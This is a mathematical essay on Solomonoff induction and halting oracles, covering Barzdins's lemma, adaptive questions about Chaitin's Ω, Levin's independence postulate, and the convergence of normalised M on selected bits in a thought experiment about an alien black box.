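Each of the two numbers takes about log2 n bits to write down. For a million answers, that is 40 bits, plus a few more to mark where the numbers end and a constant for the procedure and the list of questions. M gives each string a probability of at least about 2^(−L), where L is the length of any program that prints it. M's total loss on a million halting questions is therefore at most about 40 bits plus these smaller terms. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so M makes at most about that many wrong guesses. For the 8,760 questions that the scientists can ask in the box's first year, the two numbers take about 26 bits.

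This depends on the list being fixed. If the scientists can choose each question based on earlier answers, the count no longer determines the string, and the answers can be much harder to predict.

The figure of 40 is also higher than necessary, because a description of the answers must specify where they end, and prediction doesn't require that. A program can round the list up to 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576 questions, and use the number of halting programs on the longer list. The count takes about 21 bits and the exponent takes a few more, and the output begins with the million answers that the scientists recorded. So M's loss is at most about log2 n bits, again plus lower-order terms.

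For complete descriptions, the factor of two is sometimes necessary. The counting argument applies to any computably enumerable set, a set of numbers whose members a program can list one by one, without ever confirming that an unlisted number will stay off the list. The programs that halt form such a set. Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* proves that for some of these sets the shortest description of the first n answers reaches 2 log2 n bits, minus a constant, for infinitely many n. The length can't stay that high for every n because, according to the survey by Barmpalias and Li (2011), *Kolmogorov complexity and computably enumerable sets*, every such set also has infinitely many n at which the first n answers take only a constant number of bits more to describe than n alone.

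### Why no computable forecaster can do this

In 1968 Jānis Barzdins proved two results about computably enumerable sets, now known as Barzdins's lemma. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state both in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*. First, by the counting argument, someone who already knows n needs at most log2 n bits plus a constant to specify the first n answers for any such set. Second, there is a computably enumerable set for which, under any time limit that can be calculated from n, a program that prints the first n answers must have at least c · n bits, where c is a positive fraction that depends on the limit.

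The second result rules out good computable forecasts of this set. A computable forecaster can serve as a compression method whose code for a string is only a bit or two longer than the forecaster's loss on it. Because the forecaster always finishes its calculations, the decompression time can be computed in advance. The second part of the lemma then implies that the forecaster loses at least a constant fraction of a bit per answer in the long run. Even if that fraction is only a thousandth, the forecaster loses at least 1,000 bits on a million answers and a million bits on a billion, while the two-number description limits M's loss to about 40 and 60 bits.

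The same is true of the full list of halting questions. For each number i, one can write a program that halts exactly when i is in Barzdins's set. In a standard numbering of programs, that program's place on the list is at most a constant multiple of i. A computable forecaster that did well on the halting questions would therefore also do well on Barzdins's set, which is impossible.

Slow computation alone doesn't explain this. Daylight and colleagues prove that for any computable time limit, there are sequences, even computable ones, whose first n symbols can't be compressed below about n/4 bits within that limit. A slower program predicts such a sequence perfectly, whereas no computable amount of extra time is enough for Barzdins's set.

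M succeeds here because it includes programs that wait for a given number of others to halt. The regret bound doesn't explain this success, since it only keeps M close to computable forecasters, which all do badly. Programs with too low a count print wrong answers that the data eventually contradict, while programs with too high a count never print anything. At any finite time, a program with the right count may look exactly like one whose count is too high, because the last halting program on the list can run for longer than any limit calculated from n. M's exact value includes every program that will ever print the observed string, however long it takes. Anyone who approximated M by running programs for a computable length of time would sometimes miss the program with the right count, so M can predict these answers only because it is itself noncomputable.

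### Why the loss never stops growing

M's loss on the halting questions is small but unbounded, because its total loss can stay below a fixed number of bits only on a computable sequence. The same is true of computable forecasters.

M's probability for the first n symbols would fall towards some positive limit L as n grew, so at some point it would drop below 2L. We can choose a fraction q slightly below L, close enough that 2q is still above M's probability at that point. From then on, only one continuation of each length can have a probability above q, since two would add up to more than M's probability for the string they both continue. The true continuation is always above q, because its probability never falls below L. A program that contains q and the string up to that point can therefore compute the rest. It approximates M from below for all continuations of a given length until one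 exceeds q, then prints that one.

The halting answers are noncomputable, so M's loss on them grows without limit. Another result of Barzdins, which Kummer cites, gives a lower limit on that growth. For some computably enumerable set, specifying the first n answers takes at least log2 n bits, even when n is known. M's loss can't be much lower, because if it were m bits, the correct string would be one of at most 2^m strings of length n with probability at least 2^-m, and a program could find it from its position in a list of them. The translation into halting questions gives the same lower limit for the list of all programs, up to a constant. M's loss there is therefore close to log2 n, and it grows by about one bit each time the list doubles in length.

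## Data it cannot predict and a stronger predictor could

M's total log loss on a fixed list of halting questions grows by about one bit each time the list doubles in length. If the questioner chooses each question based on the earlier answers, M's loss can grow by a full bit with every answer.

### Three questions about Ω

The questions can all have the form "Is Ω greater than t?", where t is a fraction. Each is equivalent to asking whether a particular program halts. The program computes a running total that climbs towards Ω and stops as soon as the total exceeds t, so it halts if Ω is greater than t and otherwise runs for ever.

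Suppose Ω is about 0.66, which begins 0.101 in binary. The questioner starts with a threshold of 1/2. After each answer, the questioner writes 1 for "halts" or 0 for "never halts", then moves the threshold to the middle of the remaining interval.

| Question | Answer | Record | Ω lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Ω greater than 1/2? | Halts | 1 | 1/2 and 1 |
| Is Ω greater than 3/4? | Never halts | 0 | 1/2 and 3/4 |
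| Is Ω greater than 5/8? | Halts | 1 | 5/8 and 3/4 |

The answers, 101, are the first three digits of Ω, and further questions would give the rest. If the first answer had been "never halts", the second question would have been about 1/4 instead. A short program can choose every threshold, so everything noncomputable in the record comes from the oracle.

If the questioner had listed all seven thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 in advance, the answers would have been 1111100. These seven symbols contain no more information than the three adaptive answers, because they show only where the 1s stop. There are five 1s, and five in binary is 101. In the same way, the first n digits of Ω give the number of 1s in a fixed list of 2^n − 1 answers.

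### Twenty answers that settle a million

The same method works for any list of programs. In *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*, Gasarch considers how to find out which of 1,000 programs halt. "Do at least 500 of them halt?" is a single halting question, since a program can run all 1,000 and stop once 500 have halted. Ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, give the exact number that halt. That number determines which programs halt, as it did for the fixed list. In general, n adaptive questions are enough for 2^n − 1 programs, so 20 questions are enough for 1,048,575. Gasarch credits Beigel, Hay and Owings with discovering this independently in the early 1980s.

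Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues identify a key reason for the saving, which is that each question can depend on the earlier answers. Gasarch shows that there is no saving when the questions must be listed in advance, since no general method can then determine which of 1,000 programs halt with only 999 halting questions. Even when questions can depend on earlier answers, no method can determine which programs halt in every list of 2^n programs with n yes-or-no questions, whatever device answers them. Twenty questions are therefore enough for 1,048,575 programs, but adding one more program makes a 21st necessary.

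The 20 adaptive answers and the million fixed ones are about equally hard for M to predict. The programs that let M predict the fixed list contain the number of programs that halt, and the adaptive answers are the binary digits of that number. The fixed list contains the same 20 bits, spread over a million symbols.

Adaptivity matters here because a halting oracle only answers whether a given program halts, and "Is the fifth digit of Ω a 1?" is not a question of that kind. As the running total climbs, its fifth digit can change from 0 to 1 and back again, so there is no event for a program to wait for. A device that stored its information differently could give out the digits in a fixed order, as the blinking star does, without anyone choosing questions.

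### No better than a coin

The regret bound limits M's loss on n digits of Ω to n bits plus a constant, and M can't do much better. The probabilities that M gives to all strings of length n add up to at most 1, so M can beat the fair-coin forecaster by k bits on at most one string in 2^k. A program can list those strings, and a string's position in the list is a description about k bits shorter than the string. So if M beat the coin by a large margin on the digits of Ω, those digits could be compressed, which is impossible.

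That argument leaves room for an advantage that grows with the logarithm of n, because the description also has to specify n and k. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) includes a proof that rules this out. On any sequence that is random by the standards of a fair coin, as the digits of Ω are, M's probability for the first n symbols never exceeds a fixed multiple of the coin's. If the multiple is 1,000, M saves at most about 10 bits in total, however long the star blinks. Every computable forecaster has a similar limit, with its own constant, because none can beat M by more than a constant.

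A predictor with a halting oracle can use the oracle to answer the next threshold question before each digit appears, so it can predict every digit with certainty and zero loss.

### Measuring the gap

M has an oracle-equipped version, which is the same mixture except that all the programs in it can consult a halting oracle. It loses only a constant on the digits of Ω, because one of its programs asks the threshold questions. Comparing the two predictors shows how much M loses on any data by being limited to ordinary programs:

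gap on x = (M's loss on x) − (oracle-equipped M's loss on x)

If M gives a string a probability of 1/1,024 and the oracle-equipped version gives it 1/2, the gap is 9 bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this kind of difference to define the information that one sequence has about another. Under this definition, the gap is the information that the data carry about the halting problem. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (Epstein, 2022) uses a closely related measure, the number of bits by which access to the halting sequence shortens the shortest program for the data.

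The gap can't fall below zero by more than a constant, because programs can ignore the oracle. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that any predictor, computable or not, beats M by at most the information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. So a predictor whose only noncomputable part is a halting oracle can't beat M by much more than the gap plus a constant that depends on the length of the rest of its program.

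The losses below are in bits for a million symbols and omit constants and smaller terms. The coin figures are averages, and Ω is again about 0.66.

| Data | M | Oracle-equipped M | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Coin that lands 1 with probability Ω | 925,000 | 925,000 | At most about 10 |
| Fixed list of halting questions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Digits of Ω | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

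All four sequences are noncomputable (the first with probability one), but only the last, Ω, has a large gap. The fair coin has no gap because an oracle for halting questions does not help predict its tosses. For the biased coin, M with the oracle can use the correct bias from the start, apart from a loss bounded by the length of a short program, so the gap is only the extra loss M incurs without the oracle while learning the bias. Over a billion symbols, the gap would be at most about 15 bits for the biased coin and about 30 for the fixed list, but a billion for Ω.

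The oracle-equipped M has a similar weakness. Programs that can consult a halting oracle also have a halting probability, and the oracle can't determine whether those programs halt. The oracle-equipped M predicts the digits of that probability no better than chance.

### Levin's independence postulate

M's loss on Ω would not matter much if nature never produced such data. Leonid Levin has proposed a general principle that implies this, which he calls the independence postulate in *Forbidden Information*. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence x, and a k-bit set of instructions, such as an internet address, is enough to locate a sequence y in the physical world. According to the postulate, the mutual information of x and y is less than k + n + c bits, where c is a small constant. Mutual information is the number of bits saved by describing the sequences together instead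 of separately, or K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

Both sequences can contain far more than k + n bits. The record of all mathematical publications and the list of all true statements of arithmetic are both long, but Levin's postulate implies that the first contains little information about the second. Levin was mainly arguing against Kurt Gödel's hope that mathematicians could keep finding new axioms by insight, in a way no machine could imitate, until they had settled every clearly posed question.

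Epstein (2023), in *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics*, applies the postulate to the first m digits of Ω, using them as both sequences. A string's information about itself is its full complexity, which is at least about m bits here. The mathematical definition of these digits is short, since apart from a constant it only has to specify m. The physical address must therefore supply the remaining information, which makes it nearly m bits long. Epstein gives the width of the observable universe as 8.8 × 10^26 metres and the size of a very small transistor as 2 × 10^−9 metres. Picking out a spot of that size takes about 355 bits, and specifying a date takes some more. Epstein therefore assumes that a sequence can't exist in nature if its shortest address is over a thousand bits.

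On that reckoning, a star's blinks can't encode a million digits of Ω. If scientists ask the aliens' black box one question an hour from a fixed list, the year's 8,760 answers contain only about 13 bits of information about the halting problem, and the postulate allows all of them to be right. If they ask about thresholds for Ω instead, correct answers would give them a thousand digits after six weeks, so the postulate implies that the box must start making mistakes by about then.

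The ordinary Church-Turing thesis has no such consequence. Levin points out that it is useless for the sequences people see, because those sequences are all finite, and every finite sequence is computable. For example, some program contains the first million digits of Ω and prints them. The postulate does limit finite records, because it is stated in bits.

It would also limit how far the oracle-equipped M could outperform M, which the regret bound doesn't do. The halting sequence has a short mathematical definition, so any data with an address of a few hundred bits could contain only a few hundred bits of information about it, plus a constant. Up to smaller terms, the oracle-equipped M's total advantage could be no larger than that, however long the data went on.

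### Why information is hard to create

Levin supports the postulate with theorems called conservation inequalities. They show that processing a string with a program can increase the string's information about a target, such as the digits of Ω, by at most a constant that depends on the program. Adding random symbols can also increase that information, but the chance of gaining k bits is at most about 2^−k.

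The 2^−k is the chance of matching k given binary digits by tossing a coin k times. Ten tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the first ten digits of Ω, and a hundred tosses have about a 1 in 10^30 chance of matching the first hundred. The odds are the same for any given string of the same length, whether or not it comes from a noncomputable sequence.

Repeating the experiment doesn't get around this. If someone tosses 20 coins about a million times over, there is a 63% chance that at least one run matches the first 20 digits of Ω. But identifying the matching run takes about 20 bits. Epstein makes the general point that many random events make a lucky match likely, but the number of bits needed to locate the match grows by about as much as the number of bits it provides.

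Ebtekar and colleagues prove a similar theorem and apply it to anyone trying to build a predictor that beats M. The predictor can succeed only if its code contains information about data that no one has seen yet. A designer who works by a computable process, perhaps with some randomness, can't create that information and would need to have it already.

### Does the postulate assume what is in dispute?

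The conservation inequalities apply to programs, random processes and combinations of the two. A star that blinks out the digits of Ω is none of these, nor is a halting oracle. Using the inequalities to rule them out assumes that physics contains only computable and random processes, which someone who takes noncomputable physics seriously would question. Levin's original paper makes this assumption openly, describing a universe that evolves by "(recursive) equations of physics", meaning computable ones, from a hot and random beginning. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which they describe as essentially the claim that all physical processes are computable.

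Levin grants that the postulate is unprovable, but argues for it in *Forbidden Information* from how science explains things. Scientists seem able to reduce the complicated processes they observe to simpler ones, using deterministic and random models. Neither kind of model can increase the information about a mathematical target. So if some complicated process produced unlimited information of this sort, some elementary process with no further explanation would have to produce it too. Levin allows that the stock of elementary processes may change, as it did when quantum amplitudes joined ordinary probabilities, but finds it hard to expect one that produces such information. Levin thinks nobody can rule out such a source, but people can postulate that none exists, as physicists do with engines that draw power from uniform heat.

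This argument shows that no combination of computable or random parts can make a halting oracle, which is a good reason to distrust claims that a brain or a complicated machine has such powers without any new physics. The argument is much weaker against Dai's aliens, who say that the fundamental laws themselves are noncomputable. Levin admits that it can't exclude an elementary source of this kind, and the only evidence against one is that nobody has found one so far.

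Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because a noncomputable source could be very hard to notice. Suppose the binary digits of some constant of nature were those of Ω. Physicists have measured few constants to more than about a dozen decimal digits, or 40 binary ones, so their measurements would contain about 40 bits of information on the halting problem, which the postulate allows. A coin with bias Ω would take about 2^2000 tosses to reveal a thousand binary digits. Worlds like these would be noncomputable but would never produce data that break the postulate, and M would still predict well in them.

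### What counts as finding the digits

In later work, Epstein examines how the postulate fits with other ideas in physics, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, a measurement with several possible results splits the world into branches, one for each result. Suppose a laboratory measures the spins of 1,000 electrons, each equally likely to be up or down, and prints each result as a bit. Every 1,000-bit string then appears in some branch, and the printout in one branch shows the first 1,000 bits of Ω. Because the laboratory's address is short, Epstein concludes that the people in that branch have found a string that the postulate forbids.

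That branch has a probability of 2^−1000, or about 1 in 10^301. Epstein says that in a single-world theory, one can postulate that such an event won't happen, much as we disregard the chance that a broken vase will reassemble itself under the second law of thermodynamics. That isn't possible in many-worlds, because the branch certainly exists.

One can reply that a full address must say which branch the printout is in, which takes 1,000 bits, so the postulate holds. Whether this reply works depends on what it means to locate something in the physical world, and *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) notes that Levin never fully specifies this. For someone in the branch, "the printout on that desk" seems to be a good address.

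Epstein finds another conflict with constructor theory, a programme led by David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto that tries to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are not. Deutsch did not expect the halting problem to matter to constructor theory, because the theory deals only with finite systems. But the postulate covers finite strings, so Epstein asks whether it is possible to produce a long run of Ω's digits. In one sense it is, because a printer can print any string of a given length. The postulate excludes finding the digits at a short address, and a theory that only sorts tasks into possible and impossible has no obvious way to express that restriction.

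The postulate has one observable consequence. Epstein's 2022 paper derives from it that long series of measurements should contain outliers, values that look too regular or too extreme for the assumed probabilities. A series that kept avoiding them would carry information about the halting sequence. Real data contain outliers, but this only weakly supports the postulate, since ordinary random processes produce them too.

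### How long it takes to check a digit

Someone without an oracle can only wait for the running total to pass the threshold. If the digit is 0, the total never will, and no amount of waiting can confirm that.

Even when the digit is 1, the wait can be extremely long. Let T(n) be the time the total needs to reach the number given by the first n digits of Ω. Every program of up to n bits that ever halts has halted by then, so a program that could compute an upper bound on T(n) could solve the halting problem. T(n) therefore grows faster than any computable function.

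The growth starts early. Ebtekar and colleagues give figures for Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, started on a blank tape. A machine with five internal states can run for at most 47,176,870 steps before halting. With six states, one known machine runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before halting. That number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in which the number of 2s is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Yet describing a six-state machine takes only about 58 bits. In a programming language that describes these machines efficiently, anyone who checks Ω by running programs could face a wait of this length within the first hundred digits.

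Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the wait by proving that a machine halts, as they did for this one, but proofs don't remove the limit. A program could search through all the proofs from a given set of axioms and print each digit of Ω they establish. Since printing N digits takes a program of about N bits, axioms that take 1,000 bits to state can establish at most about 1,000 digits.

M's disadvantage against predictors that people could run is therefore small. Ebtekar and colleagues consider programs whose forecasts improve the longer they run, such as one that reads each digit of Ω off the current total. If such a program has a time limit, it beats M by at most the number of bits needed to specify the limit, plus a constant that depends on the program. A computer running 10^18 steps a second for a trillion years would complete fewer than 2^125 steps. Any limit of that size takes at most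 about 140 bits to specify, so a short program could gain only about 140 bits on M in that time. To gain k bits, the program would need a time limit comparable to the longest running time of any k-bit program that halts.

If a star blinked the digits of Ω, people with ordinary computers could confirm only the first few dozen, and none of their programs would predict the later ones appreciably better than M. The owner of a genuine black box could predict each night's digit by asking the box one threshold question that day. As long as the owner kept the answers private, M would fall behind by about one bit a night.

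## Using answers that cannot be predicted

A predictor that can't predict a source's output can still use what the source has already produced. If a star blinked each digit of Ω twice, no program could predict the first blink of every pair, but the second would repeat the first. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) asks whether M learns such patterns. In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Hutter remarks that "every child will quickly realize" this pattern. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't show that M will learn it, because the theorem assumes a computable law generates the whole sequence, including the odd-numbered bits.

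### A budget for the repeated bits

The regret bound almost settles the matter. A short program can give even odds on every odd bit and predict every even bit with certainty. Over a million symbols it loses 500,000 bits, so M loses at most 500,000 + c, where c is a constant. Splitting M's loss between the two kinds of position gives:

M's loss on the even bits ≤ 500,000 + c − M's loss on the odd bits

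When the odd bits are coin tosses, M loses about 500,000 bits on them, so its loss on the even bits can be at most a constant. The probability that M's total loss on the odd bits is ever more than k bits lower than the fair-coin forecaster's is at most 2^−k. Taking k = 10, M's total loss on the even bits stays below c + 10 with probability at least 99.9%, however long the sequence runs.

The same argument works for any odd bits that are random relative to a halting oracle. M's predictions are limit-computable, so a program with that oracle can compute them, and no predictions computed this way can outperform a fair coin by more than a constant on such bits.

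The digits of Ω don't meet the standard, because they can all be computed with a halting oracle. M's total loss on the doubled digits still stays within a constant of the coin's half-million bits, but the argument doesn't determine how that loss is split between the odd and even digits. M might do better than chance on some odd digits and then lose the saved bits on the even ones.

A similar trade-off can occur even on a sequence random by the ordinary standard. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes Hutter and Andrej Muchnik's example of a semimeasure that predicts every 0 in a certain random sequence with certainty. Since it can't do better than a fair coin by more than a constant overall, it must lose about two bits on each 1. If M's mixture gives this semimeasure nearly all of the starting weight, M also predicts badly on that sequence.

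### Why normalised M learns the pattern anyway

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, answered Hutter's question in a different way. Their theorem covers any rule computed by a program that always halts and outputs either a prediction of the next bit or a signal that it makes no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on some sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability that normalised M gives the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where the rule predicts. The other bits may come from any source, including Ω or an adversary.

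The proof starts with the programs that would make M wrong. Suppose the string so far is x and the rule correctly predicts that a 1 comes next. M's probability for x0 comes from programs whose output begins with x0, and all of them break the rule at that 0. Because the rule's calculations always finish, one can alter each of these programs to stop as soon as its output breaks the rule, so that it prints x0 and nothing more.

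The chance that a random self-delimiting program prints exactly x0 is about 2^−K(x0), so M(x0) is at most a constant times that number. Changing the last bit of a string changes its K by at most a constant, so x1 can replace x0 on the right-hand side. That gives:

normalised M's probability for the wrong bit ≤ constant × 2^−K(x1) / M(x1)

The numerator is roughly the chance that a program prints x1 and stops, and the denominator is the chance that a program prints x1, whether or not it then stops. The ratio tends to zero along any infinite sequence. For example, the probability M assigns to a run of 0s never falls below a fixed fraction, because one short program prints 0s forever. A program that prints exactly n 0s must also specify n, which takes more and more bits as n grows.

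That last step relied on an unpublished 2010 note by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Andreev and Kumok (2014), who study the same ratio, report the result from a copy that Miller gave them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but they have since proved a stronger theorem, so the result no longer depends on the unpublished note.

### Plain M can keep losing probability

The theorem fails without normalisation. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which plain M's probability for the correct even bit infinitely often falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount. The missing probability is assigned to neither bit. If plain M gives the correct bit 0.69 and the wrong one 0.001, normalised M gives the correct bit 0.9986.

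One procedure for finding a string with a large leak fixes a number n and approximates M from below. Whenever the value for one continuation of the current string passes 2^−n, the procedure extends the string with the other bit. Each extension excludes at least 2^−n of probability, so the process must stop, and then neither continuation has more than 2^−n. But a program given n can generate the string, so M gives it a probability of at least about 1/n², up to a constant. For n = 30, the string has a probability of around one in 900, while its two continuations have a combined probability of at most two billionths. Lattimore and colleagues join strings like this together and write every symbol twice.

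On such a sequence, plain M's probability for the correct even bit never falls below some positive constant, because M's mixture includes a semimeasure that agrees with M up to each odd bit and then repeats that bit with certainty. Since normalised M converges on the same data, the wrong bit eventually gets much less probability than the correct one, and a person who always picks the likelier bit will eventually be right with either version. The failure may also depend on how one builds M. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define M more broadly, think it occurs for some universal semimeasures but not for all.

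### Rules that sometimes never answer

The theorem also covers some rules that don't finish on every input. Lattimore and colleagues show that the rule only has to finish on every initial part of the actual sequence. Their example is a sequence that lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule can predict each of these bits by running the program until it prints something. The rule would run forever on a program that prints nothing, but the list contains none, so normalised M learns to predict the output bits however long the programs take.

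The theorem might not hold for a rule that fails to finish on the actual data. Take the full list of halting answers, with 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". A program can predict all the 1s without ever being wrong by running each listed program and outputting 1 if it stops. On the 0s it runs forever. No one can modify it to output "no prediction" there, since the modified program would solve the halting problem. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules like this, but the question is open. M's small total loss on the halting list doesn't establish whether its probabilities for the 1s converge to 1.

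### How much error before it learns

Lattimore and colleagues also asked how fast normalised M converges. They hoped that its errors, the probabilities it gives to the wrong bit, might sum to at most a constant times the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false even for repeated bits. On some sequences the errors at the even positions tend to zero but have an infinite sum, so M's loss on those positions is infinite too. Since its total loss stays within a constant of the coin-and-copy forecaster's, the trade that the budget argument could not exclude does occur, with M gaining on that forecaster without limit on the odd bits.

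This happens because M's values can only be approximated from below. In the game Bauwens and Kuznetsov use for the proof, one player gradually reveals weights on the branches of a tree, and the other must send probability down the branches to match them without taking any back. Probability sent down one branch too early is unavailable when a large weight appears on another. Andreev and Kumok, who studied an earlier version of the game, show that a player who knew all the weights in advance could split the probability in proportion and keep the relevant sum below 1.

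The errors add up slowly, to at most about the square of log N over N symbols, apart from smaller factors and a constant. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the known bound on it is exponential in the length of the rule. For a 100-bit rule the bound exceeds 10^60, too large to limit the errors in any record that people could collect. Nobody knows whether a much smaller bound holds for rules in general.

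Bauwens and Kuznetsov find an error bound for classification, where the inputs are unrestricted symbols and a rule supplies their labels. One of their examples is sorting films into colour and black-and-white. The rule may be short even though no simple law describes which films exist. If the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows roughly as the cube of the classifier's length.

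Suppose that the even bits record whether the sun rose, with 0 for yes, and the odd bits come from a black box with no known connection to the sun. The sun rises every day. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some outputs of the box, multiplying M's daily probabilities of a sunrise from any date onwards gives zero. This happens because M's probability that the sun will fail to rise the next day approaches zero too slowly for the daily values to have a finite sum. If the box produced only 0s, the product would approach 1 as the starting date moved later. The harmful outputs are all noncomputable, and every computable law gives them a total probability of zero, so they are a danger only in a noncomputable world, and perhaps only if the box's outputs are chosen maliciously.

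When people know in advance which symbols they want predicted, they can solve this simply by using a variant of M that Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe. It takes the other symbols as given and assigns probabilities only to the ones in question. Here it assigns no probabilities to the odd bits, so the budget argument applies directly to the even bits. For a rule of k bits, the errors add up to at most k × ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the box produces. For a 100-bit rule, that is about 69 plus the constant.

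### Rules that give only a probability

Suppose each even bit repeats the preceding odd bit only 90% of the time, at random. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether normalised M's probabilities converge to 90% in such cases. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this convergence unlikely.

The regret bound doesn't apply to a rival that uses M's own probabilities on the odd bits and the 90% rule on the even ones. The rival needs M's step-by-step predictions, which no program can compute or approximate from below, so it isn't in M's mixture. This rules out the obvious proof that a constant limits M's regret against this rival. In that proof, all of the regret would come from the even bits, because the two have identical losses on the odd bits.

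*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) adapts this proof to a different predictor. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random in borderline cases where any definite answer could produce a contradiction. A universal mixture over such programs includes rivals built from its own predictions. For a rule with a 100-bit description, the mixture's expected total squared error at the chosen positions is at most about 35 plus a constant. The rule may be vague, for example giving only a probability range of 60% to 80%, and the theorem then measures how far the prediction falls outside that range.

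Kusum states that this does not resolve the question for ordinary M. It does show that the reflective predictor's predictions converge to one half for the coin tosses described in a forum post. The post, *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, asks whether predictions for fair coin tosses at the odd positions converge to one half when an adversary sees the tosses and chooses the even bits in a noncomputable way.

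### A sheet of a thousand digits

In a 2011 online discussion of the alien box, a commenter replaced the box with a sheet of paper that aliens sell us, listing what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Ω. We verify the first few digits quickly, and a few more over the next generations. The commenter argued that because Ω is random, Solomonoff induction would give the next digit a 50% chance of being correct however many earlier digits had been verified, whereas people would become more and more confident in the sheet.

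The figure of 50% is about right for a digit of Ω that M has never seen, but here M's data begins with the thousand digits on the sheet. Each check adds a digit that either matches the sheet or doesn't, and "the checked digit equals the one on the sheet" is a very short rule.

The budget argument does work here, because the whole sheet comes before the first check. M's mixture includes a semimeasure that gives the sheet the same probability as M does and then predicts the checks by copying the sheet. If that semimeasure takes 40 bits to describe and every check succeeds, M's total loss on the checks is at most about 40 bits, whatever the sheet contains. M can therefore give the correct digit a probability of one half or less in at most about 40 of the thousand checks, so the claim that it would stay at 50% throughout is wrong.

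In a two-forecaster model of this change, both forecasters read the sheet. One then treats each check as a coin toss, and the other copies the sheet. The copier starts with about a millionth (2^−20) of the coin forecaster's weight, and each match doubles its relative weight.

| Digits checked, all correct | Copier's weight ÷ coin's weight | Probability that the next digit matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 50.05% |
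| 20 | 1 | 75% |
| 25 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 30 | 1,024 | 99.95% |

The commenter's number may be nearly right for a short record, although the reason given for it is wrong. With a longer copying rule, M might still assign a probability close to 50% to the next digit after the few dozen digits that people with ordinary computers could confirm. But someone who began with a 10% probability that the sheet was genuine would be over 99% sure of the next digit after ten matches. In the two-forecaster model, they could gain about 17 bits on M over the whole sheet.

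The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues doesn't help here because it covers only the limit of infinitely many predictions. It doesn't bound how many checks M needs to learn the rule, and the sheet allows only a thousand. The theorem would apply if a star blinked out Ω's digits without end and each digit were eventually followed by a correct check. The probability that normalised M assigns to a successful check would then tend to 1.

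The commenter also pointed out that the digits nobody ever checks are still either right or wrong. M's predictions don't cover those digits, because M predicts only what will appear in the data.

### Forecasting when programs stop

A comment under another forum post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, proposes a way to use the box's answers for prediction. A forecaster gives the box some programs, records which ones it labels as halting, and then runs them all. At each step, the forecaster assigns a small positive probability of stopping to the programs labeled as halting and zero to the rest. Since the box might be a fraud, the forecaster averages these forecasts with those of a fallback method. If the fallback has a weight of 1%, the combined forecasts lose at most about 6.6 bits more than the fallback alone. The commenter expects Solomonoff induction to find this strategy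 because it is computable.

If that claim is about total loss, it follows from the regret bound. A program can carry out the strategy, because the strategy only has to read the box's answers, not predict them well. On a record that contains each program, then the box's answer, then a 0 for every step the program keeps running, M's total loss exceeds the strategy's by at most a constant.

The theorem on selected bits adds a guarantee about individual forecasts, but only for those that follow the answer "never halts". The rule "After the answer 'never halts', the next symbol is 0" always finishes running. If the box is genuine and the record contains infinitely many symbols that follow this answer, normalised M's probability for them tends to 1. A few mistakes by the box would not change this, because a slightly longer rule can list them as exceptions. For programs that the box says will halt,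 the strategy gives only a small probability at each step, and the theorem doesn't cover rules that give probabilities.

However, M doesn't need the box for this task. Anyone can compute whether a program stops at its thousandth step by running it for a thousand steps. M's mixture includes a forecaster that does this before each symbol, regardless of how long it takes. That forecaster is right about both kinds of program, and the theorem fully applies to it. (Similarly, if people manage to check a digit of Ω on an ordinary computer, some program in the mixture performs the same computation.) The box's answers are valuable to people because people can't run a program ahead of the machine they are watching.

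The answers would help M predict data that no finite run can settle. Suppose the aliens supply a second box and the scientists put every question to both. If they choose each question based on earlier answers, as in the search for Ω's digits, each new answer from the first box may be as hard to predict as a coin toss, but the second box then repeats it. The probability that normalised M assigns to the repeated answer tends to 1, but the theorem does not show whether, at one question an hour, that takes a week or a billion years.

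## Whether the predictor can come to believe in a halting oracle

M can learn to rely on the aliens' box when forecasting which programs will keep running, just as a person convinced that the box is a true halting oracle would. Dai objects that M still can't come to share that belief.

Dai first made the complaint in 2005, with the example of the artificial intelligence that blocks the sale because it gives halting oracles probability zero. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai applied the complaint to minds in general. People invented M's starting weights and later suspected that the weights were wrong, but an agent with those weights built in could not come to suspect this. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai stressed the contrast with people, who would give aliens' claim to have a halting oracle a small but positive probability. Evidence can raise a small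 probability but not a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence.

### What has probability zero

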